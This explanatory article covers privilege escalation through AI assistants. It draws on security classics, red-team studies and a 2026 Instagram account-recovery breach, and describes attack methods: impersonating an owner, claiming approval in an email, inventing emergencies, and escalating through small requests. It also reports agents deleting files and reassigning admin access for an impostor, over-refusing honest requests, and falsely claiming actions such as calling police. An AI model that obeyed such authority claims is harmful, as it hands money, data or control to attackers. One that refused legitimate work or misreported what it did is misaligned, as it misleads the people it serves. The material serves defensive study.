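# Talking an AI assistant into granting authority, and permission limits enforced outside the model

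## Authority, permission and escalation: what the words mean

Privilege escalation, in computer security, means getting a system to do something that its rules reserve for somebody else. The older kinds mostly exploit flaws in software. For example, a customer of an online bank gets into another customer's account, or into pages meant only for the bank's administrators. Assistants built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it) have added a method that needs no such flaw. Somebody claims to be a manager, or says that a manager has already approved a request, and the assistant uses its own access to carry the request out. Somebody can also talk the assistant into changing the record of who is allowed to do what.

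Developers can train and instruct the model to distrust attempts to talk it into granting authority. They can also set limits in the ordinary software around the model, where nothing written in the conversation can change them. Deciding how much to leave to the model requires understanding a few concepts, most of them from the 1970s and 1980s, whose technical meanings are narrower than their everyday ones.

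### How an assistant acts

A language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move money or open a file itself. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does the rest. The harness combines the operator's standing instructions, the customer's messages and any records or documents it has fetched into one text, which it passes to the model. The model returns either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request for a named action with its details filled in, such as a refund of a given amount on a given order. Software then carries out the tool call using a credential, such as the key that identifies the shop to a payment company. The harness adds the result to the text and runs the model again. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally describes one round of this cycle as starting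 with a user's query and ending when the model proposes no further tool calls.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, write the model's part as a function:

M : Σ* → Δ(A × Σ*)

The model takes any string of text (Σ*) and returns a probability distribution (Δ) over pairs, each made up of a proposed action from the set A and some further text. The string is its only input, so any information about who is speaking has to arrive there with everything else. The model only proposes an action, which takes effect when other software sends it out under a credential. The payment company that receives the call sees the shop's key, but not whose typing led to the call.

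Suppose a shop runs such an assistant for its customers and staff. The assistant can issue a standard refund of up to $50 to the verified owner of an order, meaning the customer signed in to the account that placed it. It can also issue a supervisor refund of up to $500, which only supervisors may order. Because supervisors use the same assistant, its credential covers both kinds of refund.

Such divisions are much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of an airline whose reservation agents could make and cancel bookings but could not print the passenger list, so a police request for the list would have to go to the right level of management. The supervisor refund has the same purpose, which is to have someone entitled to decide look at the larger payments.

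### Identity, permission and mere claims

In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, to authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request. To authorise is to grant a principal access to something. A principal is the entity to which a system attaches such grants, and is therefore also the unit of accountability. A permission is one recorded grant, such as one that lets the owner of a certain order obtain a standard refund on it. Authentication and authorisation are separate. The shop can be certain who a customer is without her being entitled to a supervisor refund, and a rule that reserves such refunds for supervisors has no effect if the shop cannot tell a supervisor from a customer.

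Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a guard at a door who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. On a shared computer of their day, the user typed the name of the person he claimed to be, and the system then demanded a password to check that claim. An authority claim made to an assistant, such as a customer's statement that he is the shift supervisor, is like a name typed without a password. Saltzer and Schroeder held that where a system has no physical control over the user or the line, its security must depend on an identification that is either secret or unforgeable. A sentence in a chat is neither, because anyone can type it. The claim may be true, but the system can't tell from the sentence itself, and even a true claim is not an entry in the record of permissions.

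Authority, in the technical sense, is wider than permission. It includes everything a principal can bring about, whether through its own permissions or through other people and programs that act for it. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to learn whether a user can get at a file, one must check whether he is on its access list, then whether he can change the list, and then whether he can change who may change it. An assistant adds another route to check. A customer who has no permission for a supervisor refund but can talk the assistant into issuing one has, in practice, the authority to get it.

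### The confused deputy

The standard example of a person exercising authority through somebody else's program comes from Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its licence, and the output overwrote the billing records.

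Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. If the compiler refused to write into other people's directories, customers would lose a useful feature. The programmers could not reasonably have made it refuse SYSX specifically, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code, and somebody with proper access might want output there. Checking for the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files exposed, along with any the company added later. The code had been correct until the company granted the licence.

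Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who had started it and the licence, and could not specify which to use for which purpose. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy was persuaded by another remedy, the capability, which is a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer would supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write there.

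The shop's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. Its credential covers supervisor refunds for a good reason, and the customer supplies the order, the amount and the story. But a programmer would find it harder to tell which part of the assistant's request came from the customer, because a model composes its tool call from everything it has read, whereas the compiler copied the file name unchanged.

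*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the usual definition of ambient authority, which is authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work like this: a program requests a file by name without presenting a particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails. A program that cannot identify which authority it is using cannot restrict each one to its purpose, so it cannot safely use any of them on someone else's behalf. The paper adds that keys alone do not solve this, because a keyholder who tries every key in every lock can be misled just as easily. An assistant that uses a single credential for every tool call has ambient authority in its plainest form, and the $300 refund goes through because the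 assistant can issue it, regardless of who wanted it.

### Limiting the deputy and checking its requests

A partial remedy is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. Tymshare's compiler did not need a licence over a whole directory. Yet a licence for the statistics file alone would still have let a customer ruin the statistics by naming that file, as Hardy warned anyone attempting a fix without capabilities. The shop faces the same limit. It could give its supervisors a separate assistant and remove the supervisor refund from the one that serves customers. The customer assistant would still be a deputy that could refund the orders of thousands of customers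 while talking to one of them at a time.

Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object against the record of permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that such a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that its designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a supervisor leaves the job at noon, a check of their authority from that morning is out of date by the afternoon. For the assistant, identifying the source is the harder requirement to meet. The model writes each tool call after reading a customer's messages and perhaps several documents, so it is not obvious whether the source is the model, the customer or whoever wrote the documents.

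The mechanism that does the checking is called a reference monitor. The idea became standard through Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the United States Air Force. A reference monitor must run on every access, be protected from unauthorised changes, and be small and simple enough for people to examine in full. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, so it had to plan for hostile users. The study's panel argued that controls must therefore cover both each user's actions and the many parts of the operating system when they act on a user's behalf. The point about acting on a user's behalf applies equally to Hardy's compiler, described sixteen years later, and to an AI assistant. The panel wanted the mechanism to be open to full examination because testing could not establish that a system was secure. Every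 attempt it knew of by "tiger teams", groups of specialists trying to break into a system, had succeeded, and Anderson noted that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

### A dishonest user and a stranger's text

The hostile user has an account and is allowed to use the system. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a general-purpose system with remote access is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. In the shop, this is the customer who lies in his own chat, so the attacker is the same person whose request the assistant is handling.

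In prompt injection, by contrast, a third party places text where the model will read it, such as in an email, on a web page or in a note attached to an order, and that text steers the model to do something the signed-in user didn't ask for. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define it as an input that causes the model to treat data as an instruction, or that lets data select the tool, the recipient or the next step of a plan. Ji and colleagues also count a malicious user's own messages, which they call "direct" prompt injection, and they call the third party's text "indirect". Keeping the term for the third party is clearer because the two situations call for different checks. With a dishonest user, the shop needs to know whether the person it has identified holds the permission. With prompt injection, that person may well hold it and be innocent, so the shop needs to know whose words produced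 the call. Authority claims occur in both situations, as when a customer types that he is a supervisor or a stranger writes in an email that management has approved the payment.

### Three definitions of escalation

Privilege escalation classically means gaining access that a user was not meant to have. Ji and colleagues describe two familiar forms from shared computers. In horizontal escalation, a user with few privileges reaches another user's resources, while in vertical escalation, the user gains an administrator's powers.

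Ji and colleagues propose a definition of escalation for assistants and other agents that applies the principle of least privilege to each action. For a user's query q, T(q) is the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it, including the details of each tool call and any messages between agents. Any action outside T(q) is an escalation.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt instead define escalation in terms of influence. Let I be the set of principals whose information influenced an action a, and let P(u, a) mean that principal u may perform a at the moment the system dispatches it. The action is an escalation if P(u, a) fails for at least one u in I. The definition does not depend on whether anyone meant harm or on how the influence came about.

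Three incidents at the shop show how the definitions apply. A customer tells the assistant that he is a supervisor and gets a $300 supervisor refund. Another customer, signed in and asking about her own order, says that an intact item arrived broken and gets a standard refund of $40. A third asks only where her parcel is. The assistant reads the correspondence on the order, which includes a stranger's email, and issues a $40 standard refund that she never requested.

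| Incident | Access not meant for the person | Action beyond the user's task | An influencing principal lacked permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer poses as a supervisor | Escalation | None, if the task is whatever he asked for | Escalation |
| Owner lies about her own order | None | None | None |
| Stranger's email sets off a refund | Escalation, if access includes effects through a deputy | Escalation | Escalation |

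The lying owner is the simplest case. She has cheated the shop, but the recorded rule lets the verified owner of an order have a standard refund on it, and she is the verified owner. Her task needed the refund, and nobody without permission influenced it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt openly accept that an adversary may use authority it already holds, and their definition does not aim to catch this. Even the classical definition might cover her if we counted what the shop meant, since it never meant to pay for intact goods, but every successful lie would then be an escalation and the word would stop being useful. If the shop wants to stop her, it can rewrite the permission to depend on something software can check, such as a scanned return. A refund without the scan would then be an escalation, and her story about the breakage would not be enough to get one.

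The classical wording is vague about whether the stranger's email gained him access. The money went to the order's owner, which the rule allows, and the stranger cannot do anything today that he could not do yesterday. Hardy's example is a reason to think the stranger did gain access, because Hardy's customer never became able to open the billing file himself either. He could only cause the compiler to overwrite it, and if that counts as an escalation, the stranger's email should too. The other two definitions count the email as an escalation more directly, because the owner's question about her parcel did not require a refund and the stranger had no permission to order one. The result about permission depends on defining the action as "a standard refund on this order". If the action were standard refunds in general, a stranger who was also a customer of the shop would have permission. Buckley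 and Schroeder de Witt do define an action without its particulars, and leave those to a separate check.

Small changes to the incident show that an action can go beyond the task without being an escalation by influence, and the reverse. If a supervisor had written the email, everyone who influenced the refund would have been allowed to order it, so there would be no escalation by influence, though the owner still had not asked for anything. Suppose instead that the owner asks for a refund and the assistant consults the courier's damage report before issuing it. Her task needed the report, so the refund stays within T(q). But the courier influenced the refund and has no permission to order refunds, so it counts as an escalation by influence even if the report is honest. A shop could give couriers that permission, but it would then have to consider what else they could do with it. Buckley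 and Schroeder de Witt discuss a similar case, in which one employee asks an agent to update a customer's record from a colleague's report. Their rule allows the update only if both employees have permission to make it.

The impostor is a harder problem for a definition that starts from the task. He asked for a supervisor refund, and the smallest set of actions that fulfils his request contains that refund, so he passes the test if it is read literally. Ji and colleagues plainly do not intend this, since malicious users come first in their list of five routes of attack. In their demonstration, a guest in a smart home tries to have the front door opened. The test works there because the team attached the guest's text to a harmless request from the owner of the house, which gave them a task to measure against. When the attacker is the only user, there is no harmless task to use for comparison.

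Ji and colleagues call the minimal set "oracle-defined", meaning that an ideal judge supplies it, and they concede that a real system often does not know it in advance. The defence they built works from labels and written policies. The ideal judge might leave out of T(q) anything the user has no right to. That would give the correct verdict on the impostor, but the verdict would come from the shop's rule about supervisors, not from the task. Comparing actions with the task is still useful where one trusted user may do nearly everything, as with a personal assistant that deletes a mailbox when its owner wanted a summary. The owner has permission to delete her own mail, so if no outsider's text was involved, only that comparison reveals the error. Even there, Ji and colleagues narrow their study by assuming that agents exceed the task only when hostile input prompts them.

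For a shop that serves the public, the workable definition of escalation is therefore the classical one, extended to include the deputy: obtaining an action one lacks permission for, either directly or through a program that acts on one's words. This covers the impostor and the stranger, and leaves the lying owner to the shop's rules on fraud. To apply it to the impostor, the shop needs to know only which account he signed in with. The stranger never signed in, so the shop can catch him only if it has a record of whose text the model had read before it proposed the refund.

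## How people claim authority they do not have

Some people claim authority by telling the assistant something that would justify their request if it were true. They may say who they are or what position they hold, that somebody has already approved the request, or that an emergency or a test has suspended the usual rules. Others make no such claim and instead make a series of small requests, each of which seems to follow from the last. People try all of these on shop clerks too, but a clerk can usually check something outside the conversation, which an assistant often cannot do.

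### Names and roles

A clerk can check a stranger's claim to own an account by asking for photo ID or calling the number on file. A model has only the text that the harness gives it. That text may include a user ID from the sign-in system, which the user cannot change, or only a display name that the user chose.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to messaging, files and other tools. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to a Discord chat server and broad freedom to run commands on its own machine, and it could rewrite its own instructions. After an agent called Ash had refused some requests, one researcher took the display name of Ash's owner and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that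 the user ID had not changed, and refused. The researcher then used the false name to open a private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its name and reassigned administrative access, which changed who could give it orders from then on.

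Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed user ID into the agent's standing instructions, though they note that an agent working across many platforms may have no such ID. The model would also still have to compare the IDs itself, and models can be bad at comparing. In *KC-Bench* (2026), customers of a simulated shop gave details that contradicted its records, such as one person's name with another person's email address. The agents were supposed to stop and ask. They overlooked the conflict just as readily when the two names had nothing in common as when they looked alike, and went on to disclose addresses and order histories. *KC-Bench* advises production systems to leave identity and permission checks to ordinary software.

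*Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) examines how AI assistants respond to a claimed position when they have no staff list or colleague to check it against. A user told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that he was one of their developers, and all five declined to accept the claim. He then asked each to devise its own test. Claude refused because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but said that good answers would show knowledge but not identity. The other three set questions, marked the answers and accepted him as a developer, although the researchers had compiled the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

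When asked whether the new status gave the user any new access, Qwen and Mistral answered no, and Llama kept refusing requests for secrets such as keys. Abbas and Xu conclude that false authentication and privilege escalation are separate outcomes. The result offers limited reassurance, because for Qwen and Mistral it rests on the models' own descriptions of what they would do, and an ordinary chat window has no supervisor refund that developer status could unlock. In the shop, harm would occur if the harness saved the model's verdict and a later step relied on it, a design Abbas and Xu warn against.

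A model can easily mistake authentication for authorisation, so even genuine proof of identity can cause trouble. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) compared ways of limiting how much a displayed identity sways agents. Hiding the identity helped most consistently. Proving it genuine raised one measure of harm in every harness tested, because the name stayed visible and became more credible.

### Approvals and emergencies

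When a model reads in an email that a manager has already approved something, that statement is its only evidence unless the harness lets it look up approvals and it does so. A clerk told the same thing could ask for the signed form, look up the ticket or call the manager.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack of this kind on ChatGPT, reported to the company by outside security researchers. The attack was an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among several plausible office tasks, it stated that the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and told it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the assistant to research the day's emails and to read and check every source that might be relevant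 to a new employee process. The 50% figure applies only to that request, which was broad and gave the assistant a reason to follow up whatever the emails mentioned. A user who asked only for a summary might have been safer.

Many companies put a filter between the agent and the outside world to catch malicious text. OpenAI says that such filters do not usually catch attacks as developed as the restructuring email. Early prompt injections were often bare commands to any AI that read the page, which a filter can learn to recognise by their form. The restructuring email looks like ordinary office mail. It claims an authorisation that nobody gave, and a filter cannot detect that lie from the email alone. The filter often has no information about whether the meeting took place or who in the company may approve such a transfer. A stricter filter would also block honest emails in which a manager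 approves something.

OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. That is compatible with the 50% figure, since the attacks researchers report are likely to be among the better ones. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the practice as a type of social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over access, money or information.

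Some people claim a special situation, such as an emergency or system maintenance, to get an exception. A clerk can check such a claim by seeing whether anyone else is alarmed or by calling the technicians, but a model has only the text that describes the situation. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher posing as Ash's owner reported a fabricated emergency and named a man as dangerous, and Ash sent a defamatory warning to its entire mailing list. Another researcher, who was not the owner and had no claim on the mailbox, told Ash that time was running out and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine.

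The agents resisted other attempts. One researcher typed text that imitated system settings and administrator commands, sometimes claiming to be running an authorised security test. The agent refused more than fourteen variations. Another researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents refused, but they checked his claim by asking for confirmation through the chat account that the impostor supposedly controlled. If the story had been true, the impostor would have vouched for himself and the real owner would have had no way to regain access.

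Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures were possible and did not estimate how often they happen. In their cases, the refused requests looked like attacks, with imitation commands or a dramatic story about stolen accounts, while the successful ones mostly looked like routine work for an assistant. Agents even ran commands, moved files and listed directories without any claim of authority, for people who had no connection with the owner, as long as nothing in the request seemed harmful.

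### Small requests that add up

When a model grants a series of small favours, its earlier concessions remain in the conversation and can help an attacker get more. A clerk in the same position has some protection, because he may remember the earlier exceptions and become suspicious by the fifth, and a supervisor can check the till's total at the end of the day.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind of escalation. An AI agent manages a person's simulated payment, shopping, messaging and other applications. A second model, playing a relative, a colleague or some other contact, messages the agent and tries to extract money or passwords. The attacker cannot alter the agent's instructions or the results of its tools, so any loss follows from the agent's own decisions. The team wrote 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists.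 A typical plan starts with a request for a trivial sum, such as a parking fee, and works up to a larger one, such as a deposit for surgery.

All eleven models lost money or credentials in some of the Chinese-language tasks. The attacks succeeded in 16.9% of tasks against GPT-6, the most resistant model, and in 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In English, where He and colleagues tested ten of the eleven, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. They found that agents often judged each payment separately. A ¥50 fee established a habit of paying, and requests for ¥3,000 or more followed.

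In one variation, the attacking model combined gradual persuasion with blunt commands to ignore the safety rules. Attacks on Qwen3-8B then succeeded slightly more often, but the average loss per task fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891. Losses fell for nine of the eleven models. He and colleagues explain that the commands cut the escalation short, so the agent either paid a small amount early or refused outright. Adding the commands raised the success rate against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 68.8% but lowered it against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%. A company that has tested its assistant only against blunt injected commands therefore knows little about how it will respond to gradual, friendly deception.

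Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, measured the effect of a first small concession. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for instructions for making controlled drugs, with and without seven classic persuasion techniques, in 126,000 conversations. Overall compliance, which included partial answers, rose from 35.3% to 51.3% with persuasion. With the technique they call commitment, in which the model first answers a similar but milder request, it rose from 47% to 83%. The example they publish has two exchanges in the persuasive version and only one in the plain version, so some of the increase may come from having a compliant answer already in the conversation, though an attacker benefits whatever the cause.

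These requests were for forbidden information, and nobody claimed a permission that could be checked against a company's records. The experiment is evidence that persuasion affects how models respond, but the shop cannot use it to estimate how often someone posing as a supervisor would get a refund.

Guilt can drive the same escalation. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them. One of them objected, with reason, and then rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory, revealed part of its internal files and finally agreed to leave the server. It refused only to erase its entire memory file. The owner reversed the agreement to leave with a single message, which suggests that Ash had no settled way of weighing different people's wishes.

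### Why the claims work

A model's only input is text, so a claim and the evidence for it arrive in the same form, and a liar can write both. The harness can mark some of the text as coming from the operator or the sign-in system, but the model still has to weigh those marks properly against everything else it reads. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about OpenClaw, whose standing instructions name the owner but don't link that name to anything the model can verify. They add that the agents had no dependable way to rank the people they dealt with, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively.

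Models' inclination to comply probably comes from training. Meincke and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on models, but they offer a plausible explanation. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, in which people defer to experts and stick to what they have started. Developers then adjust the models using human ratings, and raters prefer answers that seem polite, helpful and cooperative. Shapira and colleagues likewise suspect that Ash conceded so much because it was trained to be helpful and responsive to distress.

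The effect of a grand title is less clear. In the drug experiment, compliance rose from 25% to 35% when the request came from a famous scientist instead of a stranger. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had models argue with each other in unequal roles and found that the persuader succeeded more often when it had the higher status, especially among small models. But *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the authority behind a stated norm, from a casual remark by a few colleagues to an order from the top of the company, and found that average conformity across eight models stayed between 80% and 88% and did not tend to rise with rank.

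The experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, since winning an argument differs from going along with a norm. But their results are consistent if models respond mainly to being told that something is expected or allowed, and only somewhat to who supposedly said it. An attacker would then have little need to find out which manager's name is persuasive, and watching only for impressive titles would be a mistake.

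In *SEA*, agents could check claims by calling relatives, searching their contacts and looking through past transactions, but on average they verified only about 14.5% of the points that needed verification in the Chinese tasks. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, but 75% of the attacks on it still succeeded. In the hardest tasks, the attacker had accomplices who answered the agent's questions and confirmed the false story, and some agents then went ahead with more confidence.

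He and colleagues argue that being able to verify claims is the main defence, because attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent could not reach anyone. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because in those tasks the attacker also knew far more about the victim, including medical records and past payments, and either difference could have caused the increase. Qwen3-8B also failed 72.5% of the easiest tasks, in which the attacker knew little and the relatives would have denied the attacker's claims if the agent had called them.

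Telling an agent to be careful makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it can also make the agent refuse more honest requests or make more false claims about what it has done. Adding a safety prompt cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese from 18.1% to 0.6%. But when He and colleagues had real contacts make honest requests, with every means of confirmation available, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them without the safety prompt and 55% with it. With GLM-5, the prompt reduced successful attacks from 61.8% to 36.9%, but the agent more often claimed to have done things it had not done. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports calling the police when it has called nobody. A company that measured only successful frauds would miss both problems. For this reason, *DUMA-Bench* (2026), another test of support agents, includes a customer who completes verification properly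 and asks for a refund, as well as a caller who claims a manager's authority to change an email address.

Training can reduce this susceptibility. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks and cut their success rate from 84.3% to 38.8%, while the trained agent refused only 5% of honest requests. That is a large improvement for a small model, but more than a third of attacks still succeeded.

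### The comparison with fraud against staff

Much of this is familiar from fraud against people. Swindlers have always posed as managers and invented emergencies, and a sceptic could say that businesses have learned to live with it. People still fall for such frauds. He and colleagues, who based their scenarios on recorded cases, cite the United States Federal Trade Commission's figure of $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2025. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, quotes Verizon's finding that social engineering was the second most common pattern of data breach in its 2025 report, at 17%. Neither *SEA* nor *Agents of Chaos* put human clerks through the same tasks, so they do not show that an assistant is easier to fool than the person it replaces. OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would eventually resist deception better than a human, but says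 that using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost.

Lessons from staff training also apply to AI assistants. Businesses tell clerks to call back on a known number and to be suspicious of urgent requests, and neither rule requires the clerk to detect a lie from its wording. Clerks will still sometimes make mistakes, so businesses also limit what any one of them can give away. OpenAI concludes that AI agents need similar limits.

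A caller who fails to persuade a clerk can try again, but the clerk may know his voice by the third call and will probably warn the next shift. Unlike the clerk, an assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier attempts. Ash's suspicion of the impostor did not carry over to a new channel. Several researchers had tried to pass as an owner and failed before one found an approach that worked, and the earlier failures had few consequences for them.

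Some arithmetic shows why a low failure rate may offer little comfort. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, an assistant that gives in 2% of the time would have about an 87% chance of giving in at least once in a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that refuses a particular story for a stable reason will probably refuse it again, which lowers the chance, while an attacker who learns from each refusal raises it. Models still vary from one run to the next, which is why Meincke and colleagues held 500 conversations for every combination of model, drug and prompt they tested.

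The other difference is scale. A trick that works on one clerk may fail on the next, but one that works on a model may work at thousands of businesses that rent it. The labour also differs from that of telephone fraud, because a model can hold the conversations. He and colleagues spent about an hour designing each task, after which a model could repeat the conversation any number of times. The design work still seems to need people. When models wrote the attack plans as well, the best set succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 31.3% of tasks, compared with 84.3% for plans written by humans.

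AI agents can regain some of a clerk's ability to notice repeated attempts by sharing what they have seen. In *Agents of Chaos*, one researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied and Doug refused. When they later posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, Doug pointed out that the researcher was working through the same steps with both of them, and Mira became more cautious. This happened only once, and agents that share conclusions can also share mistakes, as the same pair did when they agreed to trust a chat account that might have been stolen. A shop's own systems can keep a more dependable record. Its harness can count how many times an account has asked for a supervisor refund this week, even though the model answering today's message has never seen the earlier ones.

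## The Instagram account recovery breach of 2026

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant to help them get in. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the assistant for people who had lost access to their own accounts. Anyone who asks for a password reset is in effect claiming authority as the account's owner. Many commentators blamed the language model for accepting that claim, while Meta blamed a faulty check in ordinary software, which would require a different fix.

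### What Meta told the states

The fullest first-hand account is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska. It concerns High Touch Support, an AI-assisted account recovery tool that users could ask to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any request where the address given differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path", it did not check this properly and sent links to addresses unconnected to the account. Whoever received a link could set a new password, and could then log in unless the owner used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

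Intruders may have been able to see private messages, contact details, dates of birth and linked services. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, they had looked at.

The letter reports 37 affected users in Nebraska. Meta reported a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Maine Attorney General's public register, *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The entry dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. It gives no end date, but Meta told Nebraska that it closed the route on the day it found the attacks, which would make the breach just over six weeks long.

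Meta counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, they did not have two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably got into the account. It calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of those logins may have been the owners' own, and SecurityWeek reports the same caution about the total. But the bound covers only accounts that meet Meta's criteria. The figure would exclude any account that attackers entered despite two-factor authentication, and perhaps any they took before 17 April. The first report of the Maine filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gives the figure as "at least 20,225", presenting Meta's maximum as a minimum.

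### Conflicting figures and dates

The New York Times report *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) drew on internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The 20,000 figure matches the Maine filing, so the 34,000 total probably measures something different. For the other 14,000 accounts, the attackers may have reset the password but been unable to log in, for instance because the owner had two-factor authentication. That would fit Meta's way of counting, but neither Meta nor the reporters have confirmed it.

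Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relayed researchers' claims that the attack worked even on accounts that had it, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* stated that the attackers had bypassed it entirely. But Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers who published a video of the attack said it had failed on every account with two-factor authentication. Meta said the same in its letter. Meta had a reason to understate the damage and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate it, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the protection worked. Meta's total can't confirm this, because Meta left accounts with two-factor authentication out of it.

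The starting date is also uncertain. Engadget cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, the month Meta extended the assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. People may have discussed the weakness before anyone used it successfully, or Meta may have missed the earliest cases.

The Decoder reports an emergency fix on Friday 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. But Krebs on Security reports that the method began to spread on Telegram on Sunday 31 May, and that intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official that weekend, once instructions were circulating. This account is hard to reconcile with a complete fix on Friday. If Meta's dates are right, it discovered the attacks the day they became widely known, after attackers had taken an average of about 460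 accounts a day for six weeks.

### Gullible model or missing check

Security experts in *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, a Reuters report published by Inside Retail, call the attack prompt injection. The label fits only in its wider sense, because the attacker was the person talking to the assistant. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the attack hardly qualified. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process, which meant a single request could lead to an account takeover.

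Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy", which fits better. The tool could start a reset on other people's accounts, and the attacker, who had no right to a reset, got the tool to start one for him. But the term does not identify which part failed, because it covers both a model that accepts a false claim and a program that fails to compare two addresses. Hardy's compiler, for example, contained no AI and was not persuaded of anything.

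Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, blamed the model. He wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but that nobody could block the many others as a class, and that chatbots built on language models were not trustworthy enough for the job. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". The technology site The Next Web published both views. Its article *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* said that security depended on whether the agent could verify who was asking. *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* faulted Meta for releasing the assistant without the checks that human staff would have applied.

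If the decisive fault was that the model was too easily persuaded, success should have depended on how attackers phrased their requests, and a less compliant model should have refused many of them. If the missing check was decisive, any request with the wrong address should have worked once the assistant passed it on, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have been just as unsafe. Reports that the attack was easy fit the second explanation, but they would also fit a very compliant model. A record of failed attempts would help distinguish the two, but Meta's letter does not include one.

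Meta's letter is good evidence that the system sent links to the wrong addresses and was supposed to reject such requests. The letter does not show whether the model decided to send each link or only collected an address for a fixed program to use. Press accounts in which hackers "tricked" or "convinced" the AI are therefore partly inferred from videos and screenshots of the conversations.

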